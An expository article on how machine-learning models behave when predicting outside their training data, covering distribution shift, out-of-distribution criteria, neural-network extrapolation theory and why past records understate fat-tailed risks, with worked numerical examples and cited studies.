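# Machine-learning extrapolation beyond the training data and the risks of fat-tailed distributions

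## What extrapolation and fat tails are

In machine learning, extrapolation means making predictions for conditions outside the range of the training data. A forecaster who fits a model to thirty years of river levels is extrapolating when they use it to predict a flood higher than any in those years. So is a hospital that uses a diagnostic model on a kind of patient absent from the model's training data. A fat-tailed distribution is a probability distribution in which very large values are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve, so a few of them can outweigh many ordinary ones. Losses on financial markets are a standard example. The two subjects are connected because every training record is finite and is most likely to lack the largest events.

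### Fitting a model to a sample

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised, which means that an algorithm works from examples that come with the right answer. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets out the procedure. The training sample consists of n pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), where X is the input (a patient's measurements, say) and Y the outcome to predict. There is a set of candidate rules h, each of which turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on each mistake. The algorithm looks for a rule whose average loss on the sample is small:

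L̂(h) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. But the user cares about the expected loss L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], the average loss over all the cases that could still come. Nobody can compute it directly because the distribution is unknown.

If losses lie between 0 and 1 and there are M candidate rules, the probability that any of them has an expected loss at least ε above its average loss on a sample of n independent draws is at most M·e^(−2nε²). The exponential factor reflects how rarely an average of n independent draws strays far from its mean. The factor M accounts for the choice among many rules, some of which will look good by luck. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.03, the bound is about 1 in 65,000, which is why people trust models that do well on large samples.

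All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the training distribution, and that later cases come from it too. Seldin writes that the guarantees no longer hold without that assumption. Holding back part of the data as a test set does not help, because a test set from the same source measures the error only on that source. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) add in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that the usual guarantees also require bounded quantities or tails that fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Fat tails can therefore undermine the guarantees even when later cases do come from the training distribution.

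In one of Seldin's examples, a fire alarm that misses a fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. Suppose fire breaks out on one night in 10,000 (an invented frequency). A sample of 1,000 nights then has about a 90% chance of containing no fire, and on such a sample the rule "never ring" has an average loss of zero, even though its expected loss is 300 kroner a night. Giving fires extra weight in training would correct this only if the sample contained a fire. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes the same limitation for rare failures of mobile networks.

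A model's valid regime is the range of conditions in which data, or a justified assumption, support its accuracy. This range can differ from the range of the data. Suppose an engineer has measured how far a steel spring stretches under loads of up to 5 kg, and knows from the material that it stays elastic up to 8 kg. The engineer can trust a straight-line fit up to 8 kg. At 12 kg the spring has stretched permanently and the line is wrong, even though it still fits the original measurements.

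### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y | X), and either factor can change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same, as when a clinic starts to receive older patients but age affects the disease as before. Under concept shift, or concept drift, the relation changes, as when a new treatment improves the prognosis of patients with the same measurements as last year's patients. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on models that track what students have learned, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest kind to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model estimates. Under label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes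 but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change in a way that monitoring the inputs alone won't reveal. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives a simple example. Let Y = a + αX₁ + βX₂ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and normal, and then swap the two coefficients. If X₁ and X₂ have the same mean and variance, the swap changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor that of the outcomes. But if α = 3 and β = 1 before the swap, the average outcome for an input of (2, 0) falls from a + 6 to a + 2. Detecting the change requires comparing predictions with outcomes case by case.

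Real shifts usually combine these kinds of shift. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method splits such a drop into the parts caused by familiar but harder cases becoming more frequent, by a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and by inputs that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting the West Virginia records may address the harder familiar cases, and surveying the missing groups may address the unfamiliar ones. A changed relation may require new data from Maryland, or additional variables that explain why similar people differ in employment between the two states.

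The relation in West Virginia can be compared with the relation in Maryland only for kinds of people who occur in both states. The formal concept is the support of a distribution, which is the set of points around which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that where the new inputs fall outside the old support, the usual measure of a changed relation can take any value. For example, if the training distribution contains nobody over 70, it does not define a probability of employment at 75. Chen and Xia restore a definite answer by pairing each new input with old inputs, mostly nearby ones, and comparing outcomes across the pairs. This is sensible, but it measures something slightly different, since the two members of a pair need not be alike.

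Sometimes the model causes the shift. Seldin mentions a system that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions no longer hold.

### Where extrapolation begins

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines extrapolation as handling inputs outside the support of the training distribution, and notes that the task is ill-posed without assumptions linking the old inputs to the new. By this standard, even a value twenty standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution would not count as extrapolation, because the distribution's support is the entire number line. Engelke and colleagues therefore contrast the support criterion with one common in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values, where what counts as extreme depends on the sample at hand. In practice, researchers use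 several sample-based criteria, which can classify the same point differently.

The simplest criterion is the range of each variable. An input requires extrapolation if some variable is above its training maximum or below its minimum. This is easy to check, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, a model might use the temperatures at two neighbouring weather stations, each expressed in standard deviations from its own mean, with normal distributions and a correlation of 0.9. If the first station reads +1.5 and the second −1.5 on the same day, neither reading is unusual by itself, since each station goes at least that far in that direction on about one day in fifteen. But the difference between the stations has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations. A gap at least that large in that direction has a probability of about 1 in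 100 billion, so thirty years of daily readings would almost certainly contain nothing like it. If both stations had read +1.5, the day would have been ordinary. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) accordingly defines covariate shift on the joint distribution of all inputs and distinguishes it from a shift in a single variable.

Using the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points, we can detect the extrapolation in the two-station case. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The readings (+1.5, −1.5) fall well outside it because the data form a narrow diagonal cloud. With one variable, the hull is just the range.

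In high dimensions, falling outside the hull is not a useful warning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem that if points are spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, though the figure is only indicative because the theorem applies in the limit of large d. They then tested image collections, using the internal features of a trained network. With 10 features picked at random, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and zero for CIFAR (a collection of small photographs). Since networks classify such images well, they conclude that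 being outside the hull does not indicate poor accuracy.

That conclusion seems right about the yes-or-no criterion, but *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) suggests that distance from the hull may also matter. Every test image in CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull, but none is very far outside. Some researchers therefore measure how much of a change lies outside the hull. *Everything all at once* (2025), on the health effects of pollutant mixtures, describes a ratio for studies that estimate the effects of changing people's exposure. The ratio divides the part of the change outside the hull by the whole change, and values under 0.1 count as minimal extrapolation.

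The hull also has the opposite fault of including regions with no data. If a model is trained on patients under 20 and over 60, a 40-year-old falls inside both the range and the hull of the training data. The density criterion addresses this by measuring how many training points lie near a new point. A common tool, the kernel density estimate, places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps up. Where the sum is low, the model is extrapolating. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) uses such an estimate to divide its test data into interpolation and extrapolation regions. Of the three criteria, density comes closest to what people mean by unfamiliar, but someone has to choose the cut-off, and density is hard to estimate with many variables.

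An input or outcome is called "out-of-distribution", or OOD, when the training distribution does not cover it. The label means little without a stated criterion. For example, nearly every photograph is OOD by the hull test, but the two-station reading is not OOD by the single-variable test. Any such criterion describes where the input lies and does not determine how the model will behave there, which depends on the model's design.

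### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that governs its extreme values, and the quantity to watch is the exceedance probability P(X > x) as x grows. In a thin-tailed distribution it falls at least exponentially fast. The normal distribution is the standard example. A heavy-tailed distribution falls off more slowly than any exponential, and a fat-tailed one, in the stricter usage, does so roughly as a power law:

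P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Every fat-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but the log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed without being fat-tailed, because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential and faster than any power. Some writers treat "heavy" and "fat" as synonyms. Engelke and colleagues use the shape parameter γ of extreme value theory, which equals 1/α for a power law, is zero for light tails, and is negative for distributions with a largest possible value.

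A Pareto variable follows the simplest power law. If α = 2 and the minimum value is 1, then P(X > x) = 1/x², so 1% of values exceed 10 and 0.01% exceed 100. Doubling the threshold divides the probability by four, however large the threshold is. A normal variable has a 2.3% probability of exceeding its mean by two standard deviations and a 0.003% probability of exceeding it by four, so doubling the threshold from two to four divides the probability by about 700. Doubling it again to eight divides the probability by a further 50 billion.

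The two distributions also differ in how large an event is on average once it has passed some high level. A normal variable known to exceed four standard deviations averages about 4.2. The Pareto variable averages 200 when known to exceed 100, and 2,000 when known to exceed 1,000. So no level is high enough that Pareto events beyond it will probably be only a little larger. The Pareto variable also has a mean of 2 but an infinite variance, which makes averages from past data unreliable.

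A fat tail in losses is easily confused with a long tail of cases. A fat tail concerns the size of losses, while a long tail of cases is a very large number of different situations, each of them rare. The confusion is worse because "long tail" is used in both senses. *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to an online AI safety textbook, uses "long-tailed" as the opposite of "thin-tailed", while people who work on driverless cars usually mean the huge variety of unusual situations on the road.

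A system can face many kinds of rare situation without having fat-tailed losses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a delivery robot can meet 100,000 kinds of unusual situation, each on one trip in a million, so that about one trip in ten brings something unusual. After a million trips, some 37,000 of the kinds will still be missing from the record, and about one future trip in 27 will bring one of them. If the worst result is a late parcel, the losses are still thin-tailed. Earthquakes, by contrast, are a single kind of hazard, but one earthquake can cost more than all the others in the record combined. Training on more varied examples reduces the number of unknown situations, but it doesn't limit how large a loss can be.

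### Two ways to leave the record

An event can lie outside a model's training data for two different reasons, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists both among the weaknesses of fitting to a sample. The sample assigns zero probability to regions where it happens to contain no observation, and the distribution in deployment may differ from the one that produced the sample.

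If yearly losses are independent and their distribution stays the same, the chance that next year's loss exceeds all of the previous 99 is 1 in 100, because each of the hundred years is equally likely to hold the largest. This is true of any continuous distribution, thin-tailed or fat-tailed, but the tail determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. If the losses are normal and the old record is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a new record will average about 2.8. If they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a new record will average twice the old one, and one time in a hundred it will be more than ten times the old one.

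Engelke and colleagues focus on this situation, in which the training and test distributions are identical and the event of interest is improbable at any moment but bound to happen eventually. A gray swan is an event of this kind that is physically possible and foreseeable but too rare to appear in the available record, such as a storm stronger than any measured on a given coast. Because gray swans are foreseeable, a physical simulation might supply the examples missing from the record. But *Resilient Radio Access Networks* describes synthetic examples as futile for "unknown unknowns", which nobody has thought of.

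The distribution may also have shifted. With thin tails, a shift too small to matter much for typical values can greatly change how often extremes occur. If the mean of a normal variable rises by one standard deviation, the old four-sigma level becomes a three-sigma level, and the probability of exceeding it rises from 0.003% to 0.13%, more than fortyfold. At the old six-sigma level, the probability rises by a factor of nearly 300. By contrast, doubling every value of the Pareto variable multiplies the probability of exceeding any high level by only four.

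An event outside the range of the recorded data may be a rare draw from the same distribution, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed. A single event is seldom enough to tell which. If the distribution is unchanged, the old data remain good evidence, and a statistician can extend them with an assumption about the shape of the tail. If the relation has changed, the old data may be of no use for the new conditions, as Cai and colleagues warn, and researchers will have to collect more.

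## Theory: what neural networks predict where they have no data

Suppose a table lists values of x between −3 and 3 and their squares. The function x² fits the table perfectly. So does a function that equals x² on this interval and x² + c·(|x| − 3)² outside it, for any constant c. At x = 10 the added term is 49c, so the prediction is 149 if c = 1 and 2 if c = −2. More data from the same interval cannot distinguish these functions, because they are identical there. Requiring the function to be smooth doesn't help either, since other added terms can make the join arbitrarily smooth.

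This is why extrapolation is ill-posed without an added assumption, as Dakhmouche and Gorji point out in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025). Engelke and colleagues add an assumption about the shape of the tails. A trained model still returns a number at x = 10, and since the data don't determine that number, the model's architecture and training must.

### One curve, several continuations

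A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network trained on x² over [−3, 3] approximates the curve with short straight pieces. The curve has slope 6 at the right edge, and a network that continues on that slope follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 10 it predicts 51, while the true value is 100. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. The prediction of 51 assumes that the last piece exactly matches the curve's slope at x = 3. If that piece instead joins the points of the curve at x = 2.5 and x = 3, its slope is 5.5 and the prediction is 47.5.

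A decision tree divides the range into intervals and predicts the average training outcome in each. It gives about 9 at both x = 10 and x = 1,000. Averaging many trees cannot raise the prediction above the largest training outcome, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. A quadratic fitted by least squares gives 100 at x = 10, but only because whoever chose it assumed the right shape.

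Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on this curve, each with a single layer of 64 units. The networks differed in their type of unit, and all of them fitted the interval closely. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the network built from them flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, are standard in the networks behind language models. The GELU network kept growing on both sides, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side, because fitting a symmetrical curve takes units that face both ways. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, it had followed the parabola better than the other two networks, so a test at moderate distances would have given a misleadingly good impression.

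Such errors matter more when inputs fall far outside the training interval. If |x| is fat-tailed with tail exponent α and the network extrapolates in a straight line from the edge of the interval, the squared error grows like x⁴. Its expected value is then infinite whenever α is 4 or less, even if only one input in a million falls outside [−3, 3]. If the inputs were normally distributed and fell outside the interval just as rarely, the expected error from those cases would be tiny.

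### Why ReLU networks end in straight lines

Each ReLU unit is either on or off. In any region of inputs where no unit switches, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to one formula, f(x) = Vx + a, with a matrix V and a vector a that are fixed for the region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to show that the output eventually changes at a constant rate along any straight path outward from the origin. A finite network has finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight path that leaves a region can't return to it. The path must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves.

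Within the range of the data, straight pieces can follow a curve closely. A piece of width h that joins two points of the curve x² misses it by at most h²/4, so pieces half a unit wide are never wrong by more than 1/16. Extra data improve the placement of the breakpoints. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of 12 units, which allow at most 12 breakpoints, and increased the training set from 5 points to 150. The number of breakpoints actually used only rose from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. There were no data beyond x = 3 to guide the placement of breakpoints there.

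The argument from finitely many regions leaves open how far out the last region begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, and they found that predictions there become straight lines almost immediately. For a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss, they prove that the slope along any direction from the origin comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. The proof assumes an idealised network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps from random weights of a certain scale (the "neural tangent kernel regime"). Their experiments used ordinary networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always explained more than 99% of the variance. Such networks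 can't continue a quadratic, cosine or square-root function beyond the training data, and they failed to do so in the experiments.

ReLU networks can continue a linear function, but only if the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised network, given sufficient data, recovers a linear target everywhere if the support of the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. If a variable x was always positive in training, x and |x| fit the data equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both exactly. (Linear regression avoids this ambiguity because it can't represent |x|.) In the experiments, errors were much larger when a variable was constant in training or confined to one sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations harm extrapolation in the same way, because some combinations of features are missing from the training data,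 as when a photo collection shows camels only in deserts.

### Building the right shape into the network

Xu and colleagues convincingly explain why some networks nevertheless extrapolate well on tasks that are far from linear. One such task is finding the shortest route through a road network. The Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by keeping a provisional distance for each junction. At each step, it adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest sum. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, can have the same structure. If the designer builds in the minimum operation, the trainable parts only have to learn the addition, which is linear. In the more common design, which sums over the neighbours, the trainable parts have to imitate the minimum themselves.

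Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and edge lengths. The network with the built-in minimum extrapolated well, but the summing network did not. Their performance differed much less on graphs like those in training, so testing only on such graphs would have given little reason to prefer the better design.

The missing non-linearity can also be built into the inputs. In another experiment, networks had to predict the velocities of bodies that attract one another by gravity. Networks that received masses, positions and velocities did poorly on unseen masses and distances. They did better when Xu and colleagues added, for each pair of bodies, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of the distance. That quantity can be calculated from the masses and positions, so it adds no information, but it leaves the network little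 more than a sum to compute. It is also Newton's law of gravitation up to a constant, a law the researchers already knew. They acknowledge that finding the right non-linear operation takes domain knowledge or an extensive search. They also suggest that pretraining on large unlabelled collections may supply useful operations of this kind, though they did not test that.

Partial knowledge of a function's shape may not be enough to extrapolate it. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

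### Confidence far from the data

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), where f_k is its score and the sum runs over all classes. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's scores change linearly with distance in a given direction, so the gap between the highest score and the next grows in proportion to distance, and the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. If two classes start with equal scores and the gap grows by 1 per unit of distance, confidence in the higher-scoring class is 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10.

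Hein and colleagues prove that confidence tends to 100% as an input grows in almost any direction. The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region. The second condition very likely holds in a normally trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only makes confidence approach 100% further from the data. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because each unit's output fades with distance from a training point, so every class gets nearly the same probability far from all the training points.

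The researchers multiplied all pixel values in images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, both networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

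### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report a seemingly opposite result. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. That best prediction depends on the loss function. For squared error it is the average training outcome, and for an ordinary classifier it is the frequency of each class in the training data. Networks that predict both a mean and a spread reverted to the average with a wide spread.

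The evidence comes from eight datasets, which include photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a separate simple model to tell the training data from the test data and scored how well it did. The score ranges from 0.5, when the model can't tell them apart, to 1, when it always can. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant, across several network designs and three loss functions. The product-review evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had classified wrongly, and models are often less confident about those anyway.

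In the proposed mechanism, a trained layer's weights respond strongly to the few directions that familiar inputs occupy. The internal signal from an unfamiliar input points partly in other directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer until the output consists of little more than the biases, which add up to roughly the best constant prediction. Measurements inside the networks were consistent with each step.

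Predictions didn't always revert to the constant. Digit images altered to mislead a classifier produced stronger signals than normal ones, and predictions further from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted when the researchers blurred the pictures, but predicted higher and higher ages when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect it treated uneven texture as wrinkles, and say they can't yet specify when reversion will occur.

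Where networks do revert to a constant prediction, the choice of loss function can make this useful. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards in a task with ten classes, in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. The best constant prediction of the reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, which is below 0, so a network that reverts will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier on the same task never abstained.

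### Why these results are compatible

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs made longer by multiplying all their values by an ever larger factor. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues instead change what an image contains, through noise, rotation or a different artistic style, and leave pixel values at about their usual size. The same ReLU network can give large outputs in the first case and small ones in the second. If it has no biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the gaps between its scores also grow tenfold. But for inputs of a given length, the size of the output depends on their direction, and unfamiliar directions tend to give small outputs. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of length 1 or less, so it excludes the unlimited growth in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

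The quadratic example fits this account. The average of x² over [−3, 3] is 3, so a network that fully reverted to this average would predict 3 at x = 10, whereas a ReLU network predicts 51. With a single input variable, x = 10 lies in the same direction as x = 3, only further out.

Rocha and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. They claim unbounded divergence only for networks that predict an unbounded number and lack normalisation layers, which rescale the internal signals. That limit is sensible, but normalisation can't be what causes reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw the same internal pattern in networks without it. A bounded output doesn't ensure cautious predictions either, since a probability can still reach 100%.

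Reversion is also often incomplete. Hein and colleagues measured average confidence on noise images with ordinary pixel values. It was 46% for the MNIST network, against 99% on real digits, and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network, against 95% on real photographs. Confidence fell for both networks, as reversion implies, but complete reversion would have brought it down to about 10%, because each dataset has ten classes. When the researchers searched near the noise images for inputs that raised confidence, it reached 100% for both networks.

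Reversion may be the more troublesome behaviour when estimating rare harms. A damage model that reverts to its training average at an unprecedented flood level would predict ordinary damage. Rocha and colleagues make the related point that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a visibly diverging prediction.

### The convex-hull dispute

Balestriero and colleagues conclude more broadly from the success of networks on photographs outside the convex hull that learning in high dimensions is always extrapolation, and that extrapolation does not necessarily need to be avoided. The geometry behind this is sound. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the main point that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its boundary, so new points tend to fall outside the hull of earlier ones even when they come from the same distribution.

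The word "always" is too strong. In one of the simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, and adding further dimensions around it did not change how many points were needed for new ones to fall inside the hull. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A curve is one-dimensional, but if it bends through a hundred dimensions, its hull has a hundred dimensions. Having fewer than the 100 variables that Balestriero and colleagues mention does not guarantee that new points will fall inside the hull. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) found that a considerable portion of new cases fell outside it in a dataset with 23 variables and more than a million samples. When there are more variables than observations, new points almost never fall inside,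 and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull computation useless.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull should be drawn in a different space. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity in a classifier's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct data from a short description. In the compressed space, most test samples lay inside the hull, and better classifiers needed fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had warned against using compressed data to judge whether points lie inside a hull. They used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, to two dimensions. All eight methods lost that property and made the corners look like cases of interpolation. An autoencoder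 could mislead in the same way, so the compressed hull doesn't settle the dispute. But both sides agree that being inside the hull is not what makes a prediction accurate, which is the point that matters most in practice.

The usual guarantee for independent draws from one distribution covers a new photograph from the same source, even if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data. It does not cover x = 10 for a model trained on [−3, 3]. Success on the photographs is therefore no evidence that extrapolation is safe for inputs the training distribution never produces.

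Yousefzadeh and Cao want models to report how far outside the hull a case lies and in which variables, but they don't regard every such case as out-of-distribution. This middle position seems right. For example, a doctor who learns that a 50-year-old Hispanic patient is ten years older than any Hispanic patient in the training data can judge whether the gap matters for the decision.

### Physical laws and exact rules

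Physical laws often hold far beyond the measurements that first supported them. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow badly. Dakhmouche and Gorji, who give this example, attribute the difference to the variety of a model's building blocks, which they measure by the differential equations that the blocks satisfy. They prove that a network of sigmoid or tanh units approaches a constant exponentially fast on either side of its training interval. This constant need not be the one that Kang and colleagues describe. In the quadratic example, the plateaus near 20 and 23 are far from both the training average of 3 and the edge value of 9.

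As a remedy, they combined sigmoid networks of different depths into one. Averaged over several distances, the squared error outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine wave and from 0.22 to 0.15 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.002 to 0.008 for a tanh curve. On electricity data it fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. The experiments are small and their results are mixed, and the combined network still consists of sigmoid units, so its output must eventually flatten out. In addition, the proof that too little variety prevents extrapolation covers only models whose parts all satisfy one fixed linear differential equation, and sigmoid networks in general do not.

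Rocha and colleagues go further and claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their best evidence is that a ReLU network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, in an interval around zero extrapolates it with almost no error. Lack of data or poor training would presumably have caused errors on |x| as well as x², so the contrast suggests that the function's shape is the cause. They add a second condition, that the data must be sufficient to identify the true function among those with the right structure. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it is trained on only three of them it won't produce the other forty-seven.

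The claim is persuasive as a statement about exact predictions at any distance, but too strong as one about useful predictions. Their own GELU network stayed fairly close to the parabola for some distance beyond the data, and they concede that a network of saturating units can stay near a target that levels off.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that only a model committed to an exact rule can identify which distant queries its training data settle. In their example, a wave whose pattern depends on distance from a centre, recovering the rule settled 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident but wrong answers to those queries, and methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the data rated them the most uncertain. But the researchers used the true rule to divide the queries into settled and unsettled, which favours a model that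 has found it. They accept that which queries the data settle depends on the set of rules under consideration. If the true rule is not in that set, the model can be just as certain and still be wrong.

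## Theory: why past data understate fat-tailed risks

A risk estimate can be badly wrong even if the model has the right rule and conditions never change. People usually estimate future losses by averaging past losses. When losses are fat-tailed, that average settles slowly or not at all, and in most records it is too low.

### What the tail exponent does to averages

Take a Pareto variable with a minimum of 1, so that P(X > x) = x^(−α). Its density is αx^(−α−1), and its mean is the integral of x times the density from 1 to infinity:

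E[X] = ∫ αx^(−α) dx = α/(α − 1), if α > 1

If α is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, because large values become rarer too slowly to offset their size. The variance depends on the mean of X², which by the same calculation is finite only if α exceeds 2. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the general rule that the mean of X^p is finite only if α exceeds p.

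Even when a distribution's mean is infinite, the average of any finite record is finite, but it doesn't converge as the record gets longer. With α = 0.5, the largest of n values is typically of the order of n² and makes up much of the sum, so the average grows roughly in proportion to n. A thousand-year record would then give an average about ten times that of a hundred-year record.

If α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but the sample average converges to it slowly. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb complains that statistical theory deals mainly with one observation or infinitely many, while real datasets fall in between. For a thin-tailed variable, the typical error of an average shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times the data. For a Pareto variable with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks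 like n^(−(α−1)/α), so halving it takes eight times the data at α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times the data at α = 1.1.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo give a more drastic figure. At α ≈ 1.13, averaging takes 10^14 observations to gain as much reliability as averaging 30 normally distributed ones does. This number depends heavily on how one measures reliability. Applying the rate above from the first observation on gives only a few million, but even that is more than any record of floods, wars or epidemics contains.

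### The unseen share of the mean

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. In n observations, the level that one value exceeds on average is the x for which P(X > x) = 1/n, which is n^(1/α). Values beyond x contribute α/(α − 1) · x^(1−α) to the mean. Dividing this by the whole mean leaves x^(−(α−1)), and substituting n^(1/α) for x gives

share of the mean beyond the once-in-n level = n^(−(α−1)/α)

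| α | Mean | Level exceeded once in 1,000 | Share of the mean beyond it | Same share for once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 534 | 53% | 28% |

At α = 3, the missing share is barely larger than the 0.8% for a thin-tailed exponential distribution. At α = 1.1, more than half of the expected loss comes from events that a record of 1,000 observations would contain only once on average. With a record a thousand times longer, more than a quarter would still come from events expected only once in that record. Taleb's monograph covers a closely related quantity, the share of the mean that lies above the largest value in the sample. For a Pareto variable with α = 1.1 and 1,000 observations, that share averages 51%.

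Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo suggest treating any variable with α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. This seems too strict for the mean alone, since the missing share for 1,000 observations is only 1.6% at α = 2.5.

A sample average is unbiased whenever the mean exists, so its errors cancel over very many records, but only because a few overshoots offset many shortfalls. With α = 1.1, about 37% of records of 1,000 values contain nothing above 534, and these average about 5, although the true mean is 11. A single value just above 534 adds only about 0.5 to the average. One value would have to be near 5,900 to make up the whole shortfall, and only about 7% of records contain one that large. Allowing for records with several large values, roughly nine in ten still fall short of the true mean, and the median record gives an average of about 6. The remaining tenth overshoot, some enormously.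 A forecaster has only one record, and its average is probably below the true mean.

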